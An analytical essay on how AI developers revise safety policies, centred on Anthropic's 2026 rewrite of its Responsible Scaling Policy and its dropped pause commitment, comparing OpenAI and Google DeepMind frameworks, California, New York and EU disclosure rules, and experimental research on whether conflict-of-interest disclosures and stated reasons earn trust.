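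The new policy also requires Anthropic to publish a risk report every three to six months and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals that are not "hard commitments". Anthropic has kept a good record of these goals so far. In *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it kept the original wording of a goal to build a better internal method of finding ways around its safeguards. The target date was January 1, 2027, and Anthropic reported meeting the goal on October 6, 2026. A missed goal would be a harder test, because Anthropic would have to explain whether the goal was too ambitious or got too little priority.

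### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic (2026) published its reasons for version 3.0 of its policy on the day it took effect. The main argument, set out in the policy, is that the world could become less safe if Anthropic paused while other developers continued. The developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models.

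The announcement also describes three practical problems. First, tests often could not settle whether a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic's models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high. Second, governments had acted more slowly than the company had hoped. Third, some of the later safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve. The research organisation RAND had judged its highest standard for protecting model weights "currently not possible".

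Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, was more specific about the timing in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He wrote that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing the next thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to have the required security by then without pausing or nearly pausing, potentially for years. He thought doing so would be a mistake unless others slowed down too.

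Karnofsky denied that the revision was a response to high risk from current models and described it mainly as a correction of design flaws. One such flaw, as Williams and Freund explain, was that Anthropic had a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because crossing one would have triggered expensive duties or a pause.

The dates are consistent with that concern. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold for automating the work of an entry-level researcher, but that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule this out with confidence. Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced this threshold with a much higher one. It also dropped its promise to argue, once a model reached the lower threshold, that it had reduced the risks from misaligned models to acceptable levels.

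This sequence fits Anthropic's explanation that the old thresholds were too ambiguous to use. It also fits the suspicion that the company moved a threshold as its models approached it, and both could be true.

### Who approved the change

Under version 2.2, the chief executive and the "responsible scaling officer" proposed changes, and the board approved them after consulting the trust that elects most of Anthropic's directors. The announcement of version 3.0 doesn't include the directors' vote or the trust's advice. The new version took effect seven weeks before directors elected by the trust first became a majority of the board.

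In version 2.2 of its safety policy, Anthropic promised to publish changes before they took effect. Anthropic announced version 3.0 on the day it took effect, so the public could not comment in time to influence the decision. In version 3.4, Anthropic promises to publish changes "prior to or on" the effective date.

The announcement also does not name the person who led the rewrite. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* criticised other readers for ignoring financial conflicts of interest and said that Karnofsky stood to become a billionaire through his marriage. His wife is Daniela Amodei, one of Anthropic's founders. Each founder's shares were worth about $20 billion at the November offer price, although the founders have pledged to give away most of their equity.

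A long pause could have reduced the value of those shares. This doesn't show that Karnofsky's argument is wrong, and most people who know enough to write Anthropic's safety policy probably have some financial interest in the company. But Anthropic doesn't let outsiders review its risk reports if they have a financial interest in the company or a family relationship with anyone who works there. It could at least have said who drafted the policy and what interests they had.

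### The critics' answer

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that Anthropic was right to admit it would not keep its old commitments, but had still broken promises. He argued that people had relied on these promises when deciding how far to support the company, and that breaking them would make future cooperation harder.

The best evidence for this view is what Anthropic's employees had told people. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, wrote that they had assured him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Before the rewrite, when a critic said the conditions for a pause were unclear, Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, replied that they were "very clear". After it, Hubinger said he had been describing where the lines were, not promising that Anthropic would never move them.

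Karnofsky accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that the policy was binding. He was less convinced that many people had relied on it, because he had seen few specific accounts of who had promised what to whom.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as a commitment. Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, and a critic in the comments on *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit* had warned that it didn't strictly require a pause. But a promise that a company can drop whenever it becomes burdensome gives outsiders little to rely on. Habryka thought the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that the company should still be held to account for having made the promise.

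The old exception is only a partial defence, because to use it Anthropic would have had to identify a dangerous rival and acknowledge the risk at the time. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic used to promise strong protections and allow itself to weaken them if others did not follow, whereas it now promises weaker protections and will strengthen them if others do, or if it has a clear lead.

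Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but later viewed it more favourably. They concluded that it was better for the company to be honest about its limits than to make a promise it would not keep, and they valued the new risk reports. They also worried that other companies would copy the weaker commitments without publishing more information in return.

Their analysis fills some gaps in Anthropic's own account. They noticed that Anthropic had removed radiological and nuclear weapons from its list of risks without explaining why. The changelog's entry for version 3.0 has only two sentences, and one is a link to the announcement. Anthropic has published a marked-up comparison for every later version but lists none for this one. A comparison might have been hard to read because the two documents are almost entirely different, but a table of what happened to each old commitment would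 have solved that problem.

### The delay of November 2026

Nine months after Anthropic dropped the pause commitment, Dario Amodei announced on November 30 that the company had voluntarily pushed back the training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). He said that no safety or security incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic could extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

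The announcement had a date and a reason, but press accounts differed on what Anthropic had delayed. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, described a delay to the release, while Nolan reported delays to both training and release. The difference matters because a company that delays only the release can still use the new model internally, including to develop the next one.

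The delay is evidence that Anthropic will sometimes slow down without being required to. It had stated in version 3.1 that it could still do so. But Anthropic can now resume training whenever it is satisfied, whereas the old policy allowed this only once a particular security standard was in place.

Mowshowitz had promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic paused for an extended period at significant cost. Whether six weeks counts as extended is debatable, and Anthropic's shares rose roughly 7% after the announcement. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argued for slowing down at this stage but still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

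### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI revised its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, in April 2025. Under the first version, from December 2023, it planned to test both its basic models and copies it had fine-tuned, or trained further, for a particular kind of misuse. Such tests help show how dangerous a model could become if someone deliberately adapted it.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out that the new version required tests of fine-tuned models only if OpenAI planned to release the weights. He also noticed that OpenAI's published list of changes left this one out. The list may have made the omission harder to spot, because readers who see one are less likely to compare the two documents themselves.

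OpenAI was more open about another change. It wrote in the new framework that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to check first that the risks had changed, and to acknowledge any adjustment publicly.

Google DeepMind made a similar move in February 2025. In the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, it planned to put further development or deployment on hold if a model reached a warning level before the right protections were ready, or to take other steps to keep the model from becoming dangerous without protection. In version 2.0, it wrote that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones, reasoning that some protections benefit society much less if only one company has them.

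In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all "weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally" if they approached certain red lines. Its expert reviewers called this "moving goalposts". The institute recommended that Anthropic restore its pause commitment and that Google DeepMind reverse its "backsliding".

The finding shows that the change was not limited to one company, but it groups together promises of different strengths. Anthropic's promise was explicit and prominent, while Google DeepMind's allowed an alternative to pausing from the start. The institute's summary doesn't list the old and new wording for each company, so readers would have to compare the frameworks to see which company retreated furthest.

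Stuart Russell, one of the reviewers, said that companies were now planning to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". That is a harsh description of Anthropic's policy, which requires the board and the trust to approve a risk report if the case for going ahead rests largely on the danger from rivals. But promises that depend on competitors do create a problem, because if each company will be careful only when the others are, each can use the others as a reason to continue.

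### What the laws require

California's law on advanced AI, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), took effect on January 1, 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect a year later. Both laws' requirements for safety frameworks apply to developers with revenue above $500 million. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

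| | California | New York | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular review | At least once a year | At least once a year | Every 12 months, or sooner if the framework may no longer be adequate |
| After a change | Publish the new framework and a justification | Publish the new framework and a justification | Add a version number, a date and an explanation |
| Deadline | 30 days after a material change | 30 days after a material change | Five business days to send it to the EU's AI Office |
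| Enforced by | Attorney general | Attorney general | European Commission, through the AI Office |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

SB 53 requires a developer to "clearly and conspicuously publish the modified frontier AI framework and a justification". The EU Code requires more detail from companies that have signed it. They must keep a changelog "describing how and why the Framework has been updated" for every update, whether or not it is material.

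The American laws, however, require companies to publish more. Signatories to the EU's Code give the AI Office their full framework but have to publish only a summary, and only if it is needed to assess or reduce serious risks. Meta declined to sign the Code, so it has to show the AI Office in some other way that it meets the Act's requirements.

Rules like these would probably have helped with OpenAI's 2025 revision. If dropping the tests of fine-tuned models was a material change, California's law would have required OpenAI to justify it. The EU Code would have required an explanation even if the change was minor. But if OpenAI had left the explanation out, someone would still have had to notice, as Adler did.

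### What a poor justification costs

SB 53 doesn't define an adequate justification. A developer that publishes nothing can be fined, but one that writes "we updated our approach to reflect current best practice" has arguably met the requirement. California's attorney general would have a stronger case if the reason was false, because the law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. That prohibition doesn't cover statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

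California's maximum fine is also small for a large lab. Anthropic earned $1 million about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. A vague reason is therefore more likely to damage a company's reputation than its finances.

The EU can impose much larger fines. For Anthropic, 3% of the revenue from that quarter alone would be about $500 million. But the fines are for breaking the AI Act, and a weak changelog entry would not automatically break it. The AI Office would be more likely to ask for further information. The Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models only since August 2026.

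It is also hard to tell which document the law applies to. Anthropic calls the RSP its "voluntary framework" and meets its legal duties partly through a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. If only the compliance framework counts, SB 53 would not require Anthropic to publish a justification for rewriting the RSP.

An attorney general could dispute this. SB 53 defines a framework by its content, as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risks, and the RSP seems to fit that definition. No court has decided the question. The answer would have made little difference in February 2026, because Anthropic published the new policy and its reasons on the same day, well within California's 30-day limit. The law would matter more for a company that did not want to disclose a broken promise.

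### Where the rules reach governance

All three sets of rules cover some internal governance. SB 53 requires a developer to describe the "internal governance practices" that ensure it follows its framework, and New York's law is closely modelled on this. The EU Code goes further and requires signatories to define who is responsible for managing serious risks at all levels of the organisation, including oversight by senior management or a board committee.

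The rules require less explanation from a company whose framework was vague to begin with. If Meta took the power to approve releases away from its chief AI officer, it would have to revise its framework and, if the change was material, publish a justification. Google DeepMind's framework doesn't name a decision-maker, so the company could make a similar change without revising or justifying anything. Regulators could fix this by requiring frameworks to name the position or committee that approves releases.

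None of the three requires a company to give a reason when its owners or the control of its board change, and neither does New York's ownership statement. US securities law requires listed companies to report such changes quickly, but it requires reasons in only a few cases, such as when a director resigns over a disagreement.

| Change | Dated public notice required? | Published reason required? |
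|---|---|---|
| A large developer drops a safety test from its legal framework | Yes, within 30 days in California | Yes, if the change is material |
| A private lab gains a new 20% shareholder | No; New York officials must be told | No |
| A private lab's investors gain the right to choose its directors | Generally no | No |
| A listed lab amends its charter to weaken a safety trust | Yes, usually within four business days | No general duty |

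If Anthropic removed a test from its compliance framework, California would require it to explain why. Amending its charter so that the trust no longer elected most of the directors could do more damage to safety. Anthropic would have to report that amendment to the SEC, but neither the SEC's reporting rule nor California's safety law would require it to publish a reason.

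## Whether dates, reasons and disclosure earn trust

People may trust an AI company more if it dates its statements, explains its changes and declares its conflicts of interest. But whether it deserves that trust depends on whether its statements are accurate and whether it keeps its promises. People can misjudge this, trusting a company that breaks its promises because it explains itself smoothly, or losing trust in one that keeps them because it made an honest admission.

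### What a date is worth

Suppose a lab publishes a statement about who owns it and who can replace its board, and material changes to these facts happen at random, once a year on average. If this rate is steady, the changes are independent, and no later change restores the original facts, the probability that the statement is still true after *t* years is e^(−t), where e is about 2.718.

The probability is e^(−1/12), or about 92%, after one month and e^(−1), or about 37%, after one year. A reader of an undated statement can't tell which figure applies.

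Now suppose the lab must report every change within 30 days and always does so on the last day. If a year-old statement has no later entry, nothing changed in the first 335 days, because the lab would have reported it by now. Only a change in the last 30 days could still be unreported. The probability that there was no such change is e^(−30/365), or about 92%, so the year-old statement is as reliable as a month-old one.

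If the lab reports only 80% of changes, some older ones may be missing too. The expected number of unreported changes is 0.2 × 335/365, or about 0.184, over the first 335 days, and 30/365, or about 0.082, over the last 30 days, when no report is due yet. The total is 0.266, so the chance that there are no unreported changes is e^(−0.266), or about 77%.

| How the lab reports changes | Statement is one month old | One year old | Five years old |
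|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 92% | 37% | Less than 1% |
| Within 30 days, always | 92% | 92% | 92% |
| Within 30 days, for 80% of changes | 92% | 77% | 34% |

The five-year column shows the value of confirming a statement at fixed intervals. A yearly confirmation would add nothing if the lab never missed a change, but if the lab missed a fifth of changes, an accurate yearly confirmation would keep the figure from falling below 77%.

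These figures assume that the lab is equally likely to miss any change. Suppose instead that one change in five is embarrassing, and that the lab hides all of those but reports the rest. It still reports 80% of changes, and the year-old statement is still 77% reliable overall. But the lack of a later entry now gives readers no information about embarrassing changes. The probability that none has happened is e^(−0.2), or 82%, the same as if the lab had no duty to report.

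Real changes also come in clusters. Anthropic revised its safety policy eight times between September 2023 and July 2026, and five of those revisions came within five months of 2026. The average is nearly three revisions a year, and at three a year, a year-old description of the policy would have only a 5% chance of being fully up to date. An old statement is even less reliable when a company is raising money, preparing to list its shares or replacing its leaders, since these events tend to bring several changes at once.

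### Why readers should be suspicious of silence

In theory, companies might disclose embarrassing facts even if no law required it. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of this argument in 1981, and economists now call the process unravelling.

Suppose five labs each deserve a different score for their conflicts of interest, from 1 (very serious) to 5 (none). Each lab can publish proof of its score or stay silent, and each wants readers to think its score is high.

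1. If all five stay silent, readers assume that each has the average score, 3. The labs with 4 and 5 gain by publishing.
2. The silent labs now have scores of 1, 2 and 3, so readers assume 2. The lab with 3 gains by publishing.
3. Readers assume 1.5 for the remaining two labs, so the lab with 2 publishes.
4. Only the lab with the worst score is still silent, and readers can work out why.

The argument requires that disclosure is free, that nobody can fake the proof, and that readers know the company has the information. AI labs don't always meet these conditions. A lab may have promised an investor confidentiality, or its board may not know about an executive's holdings, as OpenAI's directors said of Altman's startups in 2023. So a lab's silence is a reason for suspicion but doesn't prove that it has a serious conflict.

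The argument also requires readers to be suspicious enough of missing information. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this with a simple game in which one player had private information and could reveal it to another player or withhold it. Informed players revealed good news and withheld bad news. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about what they hadn't seen, unless they got repeated feedback. The informed players predicted these reactions accurately on average, and how much they withheld was closely related to their predictions.

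*Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014) cites similar evidence from outside the laboratory. Films that studios released without first showing them to critics earned more than films with bad reviews, because some people did not take the absence of reviews as a bad sign.

The public rarely gets the repeated feedback that helps people learn. For example, xAI gave up its benefit corporation status without announcing it, and the press did not report the change for more than a year, so readers could not have learned from it in the meantime.

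People become suspicious more easily when they can see that someone has chosen to withhold something. In one of Sah and Loewenstein's experiments, advisers could choose whether to reveal how they were paid, and the people they advised learned if an adviser had chosen not to. On a five-point scale, average trust was 3.78 for advisers who revealed this and 2.56 for those who did not. Only nine advisers withheld it, so the second figure is imprecise.

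A compulsory question on a public form also reveals when an organization does not disclose something. OpenAI had to answer such a question on its tax returns, so they recorded that it had withdrawn its offer to show its governing documents.

### How disclosure can make advice worse

A company that declares a conflict of interest won't necessarily make better decisions. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) found that people with a conflict gave more biased advice when they had to disclose it.

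Cain's doctoral thesis, also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, describes the experiment in detail. The researchers recruited 147 students at Carnegie Mellon University and made each one either an estimator or an adviser. Estimators guessed the value of the coins in six jars after seeing each for about ten seconds from three feet away. Advisers, who knew that each jar held between $10 and $30, could examine the jars closely and then wrote down a suggested value for an estimator to read.

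Estimators always earned more for accurate guesses. In one group, advisers did too. In the other two groups, advisers earned more if the estimator guessed too high. In one of these two groups, estimators could read about this incentive in a note in large bold type under the adviser's suggestion.

| Average | Adviser paid for accuracy | Adviser paid for high guesses, not disclosed | Adviser paid for high guesses, disclosed |
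|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Suggestion minus the adviser's own private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of the estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's earnings per round | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

Disclosure more than doubled the amount by which advisers exaggerated. Estimators became more wary and guessed about $2.50 further below the advisers' suggestions, but this was not enough to offset the $4 rise in those suggestions.

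The harm to estimators is less certain than the bias in the advice. The increase in their errors was statistically significant, but the fall in their earnings narrowly missed the usual threshold. The students also tended to underestimate the money in the jars, which averaged $18.16, so inflated advice sometimes made a guess more accurate.

The researchers dealt with this problem in a second study, in which 261 people estimated the sale prices of local houses. Each estimator kept the same adviser for all four rounds, which gave advisers a reputation to protect, and advisers had to write out the disclosure by hand. Estimators discounted the advice significantly more when they knew about the conflict. But advisers' average suggestion rose from about $236,000 without disclosure to about $255,000 with it, for houses that had sold for between $175,000 and roughly $200,000.

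Cain offers two explanations for the advisers' behaviour. Some may have felt less guilty about misleading people who "have been warned". Others may have exaggerated more because they expected estimators to discount what they read.

A third problem is that readers find it hard to ignore a number they have seen. Cain and Moore asked 112 students questions such as how many people live in the US, after showing them a figure 50% too high or too low. They told some students that the figure came from someone trying to push their answer up or down. The figure strongly influenced the answers, and the warnings made no significant difference.

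When a lab publishes its own estimate of the risk from a new model, readers may likewise start from that estimate and adjust too little, even if they know that the lab profits from releasing the model. Publishing an estimate from someone without that interest next to the lab's own would help by giving readers more than one starting point.

### How people react to a declared conflict

*The paradox of disclosure* (Sah, 2023) reviews experiments in which disclosure made people trust an adviser less but follow the advice more. In one, ferry passengers who completed a short survey could take $5 as payment or enter a lottery that paid less than $5 on average.

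- When he made no recommendation, 8% chose the lottery.
- When he recommended the lottery, 20% chose it.
- When he also told them that he would get a bonus if they chose it, 42% did.

Passengers trusted the man less once they knew about his bonus. But they didn't want to deprive him of the money or imply that he was biased.

This pressure depends on personal contact. In another experiment, 84% of people followed bad advice when the adviser disclosed the conflict, compared with 52% when a third party disclosed it. They trusted the advice about equally in both cases. When people could change their decision after the adviser had left, the share following the advice fell from 88% to 50%.

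A director may face this pressure, though someone reading about a conflict on a company's website doesn't. Suppose a chief executive tells the board about a stake in a supplier and then recommends a deal with that supplier. The directors know they should be careful, but doubting the recommendation would mean doubting someone they have to keep working with. The experiments therefore support a strict form of recusal, in which the executive makes no recommendation and leaves before the discussion. Altman's narrower recusal over Helion would not have removed this pressure.

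Disclosure can also increase trust for a poor reason. Sah and colleagues studied consultations with men who had just learned that they had prostate cancer. Of the patients whose surgeon disclosed a bias towards surgery, 71% chose surgery, compared with 26% of the others. The surgeons who disclosed a bias may have differed in other ways, so the researchers also ran a randomised experiment with actors on video. In that experiment, 74% chose surgery with the disclosure and 65% without it, a smaller but still significant difference. Participants seemed to take "I'm a surgeon" as a sign of expertise. A lab that discloses a commercial interest in its models could benefit in the same way, because the disclosure reminds readers how well the lab knows those models.

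Readers may also give a company credit for being open. Taha and Petrocelli (2015), in *Disclosures About Disclosures*, found that people discounted an adviser's recommendation more if they learned that the law required the adviser to disclose the conflict. This suggests that people otherwise treat disclosure as a sign of honesty. In the experiments Sah reviews, however, it made little difference whether advisers called their disclosure voluntary or required. If Taha and Petrocelli are right, a lab should mark which disclosures the law requires, so that readers don't give it credit for complying.

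In an experiment with about 1,900 patients at the Cleveland Clinic, disclosing doctors' conflicts of interest had almost no effect on trust. Before their appointments, some patients were sent a letter saying that their doctor had financial ties to industry worth $20,000 or more. Afterwards, 57% of them knew about the conflict, but their trust in the doctor was not significantly different from that of patients who had received an ordinary letter, and they were no more likely to miss appointments. Only 6% of those who remembered the disclosure said it had affected their opinion of the doctor.

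Sah points out that it is hard to look for another doctor when you are ill. The public is in a worse position with AI labs, because people who stop using a lab's chatbot still face the risk that one of its models helps someone build a weapon. Disclosure is more useful to people who can act on it, such as regulators, investors, large customers and employees choosing where to work.

These results also show the limits of asking the public whether it trusts AI companies. If a survey found no change in trust after a lab disclosed a serious conflict of interest, people might have judged the conflict harmless, never heard of it or seen no alternative to the lab, and none of these explanations would show whether the lab deserved their trust.

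### When disclosure leads people to avoid conflicts

In the coin and house experiments, advisers could not refuse the conflict of interest. Sah and Loewenstein tested what happens when advisers can. Advisers knew how many dots in a large grid were filled in. The people they advised could see only a small corner of the grid and earned $5 for an accurate estimate. Advisers with a conflict could earn $10 if the estimate was at least 100 dots too high.

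When advisers could not avoid the conflict, disclosure backfired again. Their advice was too high by an average of 92 dots with disclosure and 29 without it.

In the next experiment, advisers could give up the chance of $10 and accept $5 for an accurate estimate instead. 63% kept the conflict of interest when their choice would stay secret, but only 33% did when they had to disclose it. The average error in the advice fell from 62 dots to 8, and the share of people who got the answer right rose from 14% to 35%.

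A third experiment with 248 university alumni added a group who could choose whether to disclose.

| Disclosure | Advisers who accepted the conflict | Average earnings of the people they advised |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | $1.49 |
| Required | 16% | $2.53 |
| Voluntary | 24% | $2.59 |

In the voluntary group, everyone who had turned down the conflict of interest disclosed this, mostly to show they were trustworthy. About half of those who had accepted the conflict also disclosed it.

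Advisers who accepted a conflict gave advice that was too high by roughly 140 dots in all three groups, so disclosure did not make them more honest. The average advice improved only because fewer advisers had a conflict.

This distinction matters for AI labs because their leaders can avoid some conflicts more easily than others. A chief executive can sell a stake in a supplier, as Altman did with Reddit, or decline to buy one. But a lab that needs hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of computing can't easily avoid depending on a few large suppliers, and most founders will own a lot of stock. For these conflicts, the experiments suggest combining disclosure with other protections, such as giving the decision to someone without a stake.

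Sah notes that people are more likely to turn down a conflict of interest if they know before accepting it that they will have to disclose it. A public register introduced now might discourage an executive from investing in a supplier, but it would have less effect on a stake the executive already holds, such as Altman's in Helion.

The effect of disclosure also seems to depend on workplace culture. Sah's *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms* (2019) found that disclosure reduced bias where people thought the norm was to put clients first, and increased it where they thought the norm was to put themselves first. Disclosing a conflict appears to remind people of what their colleagues expect. The same conflict form might therefore make staff more careful at one lab and less careful at another.

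### Whether a bad reason is better than none

The best-known experiment on giving reasons is in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978). An experimenter approached 120 people who were about to use a university photocopier in New York and asked to go first. The experimenter gave some people no reason, some a real one ("because I'm in a rush"), and some an empty one ("because I have to make copies"). The favour counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and large if the experimenter had more.

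| Share who agreed | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small favour | 60% | 93% | 94% |
| Large favour | 24% | 24% | 42% |

In this study, any reason would do only when the favour was small, although people often cite the study without that limit. For large favours, the empty reason worked no better than giving none. The real reason seemed to help, but that difference was not quite statistically significant. Each group had only 15 to 25 people.

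The blog post *Mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024) found 1,514 citations of the mindlessness study, some of them without scepticism. It also pointed to a partial replication by Folkes, *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984), which reported four more studies. In the first, with 82 people at copying machines, participants agreed less often when they heard one particular kind of reason, which suggests they were paying some attention to what the reason was.

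Readers of a changelog may respond to empty reasons much as people do when someone asks to use a photocopier, although the settings differ. They may accept "to clarify our intent" for a change that looks minor, and examine the reason closely only when they can see that a lot is at stake. An empty reason would then be most useful to a company for a large change that looks small, such as a new definition that decides when a safety measure applies. A lab could guard against this by describing each change's practical effect next to the reason for it.

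A stated reason should affect a reader's judgement less if a company with something to hide could have given the same one. Suppose a reader thinks a lab is equally likely to have dropped a safety test for a good reason or a bad one. If the lab writes that it "updated its approach to reflect best practice", the reader should still put the probability of a good reason at about 50%, because any lab could write that.

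Now suppose the lab writes that the test gave wrong results in a third of cases, and publishes the data. Suppose also that 80% of labs with a good reason could make a claim like this that survives an outside check, but only 20% of labs with a bad reason could. The probability of a good reason then rises to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2), or 80%. These percentages are invented, but whatever the numbers, a reason is stronger evidence if it would be hard to give falsely.

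By this standard, Anthropic's explanation for dropping its pause commitment was mixed, because others could check what it wrote about RAND's security standard but not its prediction about the effects of pausing alone. Critics also used the details it published to argue against the decision. A detailed reason may therefore reduce trust in a company somewhat at first, even if it later gives people better grounds for judging whether to trust the company.

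### How far the experiments apply to AI companies

Most of these experiments involved strangers playing for a few dollars, whereas an AI company has lawyers, a reputation worth billions and critics who keep copies of its old documents. Disclosure might therefore work better for an AI company than it did in the laboratory. Studies by Koch and Schmidt and by Church and Kuang support this view, because disclosure reduced bias in them when advisers could build a reputation or when the people they advised could punish them.

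Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that those studies made dishonesty unrealistically easy to spot. Advisers knew what range the true answer was in, and many gave advice outside it, so the people they advised could often see that they had lied. In medicine, the best treatment is often uncertain, and a doctor with a conflict may sincerely believe the advice. Cain and Banker argue that most harm from conflicts comes from people who don't notice their own bias. Cain worked on the coin experiment, so he has some stake in this debate, but the criticism is specific enough to check against the studies.

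Judgements about AI safety resemble the medical case. Tests often can't settle whether a model is dangerous, so a director with a large shareholding can honestly conclude that it is ready for release. If the model later causes harm, outsiders may not be able to tell whether the director was biased or unlucky. Disclosing the shareholding would warn people about possible bias but wouldn't show them how much to correct for it.

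Ownership and voting rights are matters of fact, unlike a lab's opinion of its own model. If a lab states that nobody holds more than 10% of its votes and a court filing later shows that someone holds 30%, the lab's statement is clearly wrong. The conditions in the more favourable experiments are therefore more realistic for a list of shareholders than for such an opinion.

Company disclosures also have many readers, whereas each estimator in the coin experiment had to spot the exaggeration alone. When OpenAI left a dropped safety test out of its list of changes, a former employee noticed and said so publicly. The average reader doesn't have to be sceptical as long as a few experts are, those experts have the documents, and other people listen to them.

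The best evidence that disclosure can change organisations comes from outside the laboratory. Sah and Loewenstein describe how Los Angeles restaurants improved their hygiene after they had to display standard health ratings, and how car makers changed their designs after they had to disclose their cars' rollover risk. A student association encouraged many US teaching hospitals to adopt stronger conflict-of-interest policies by publicly grading the ones they had.

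In all three cases, people could compare organisations on the same measure. Labs do not yet report conflicts of interest in a common format, and the AI Safety Index does not grade such conflicts separately. Diners can also go elsewhere the same evening, so restaurants had a stronger and more immediate incentive to improve than an AI lab would have. The hospital grades are probably the closer comparison, since they worked even though patients can't easily change hospitals.
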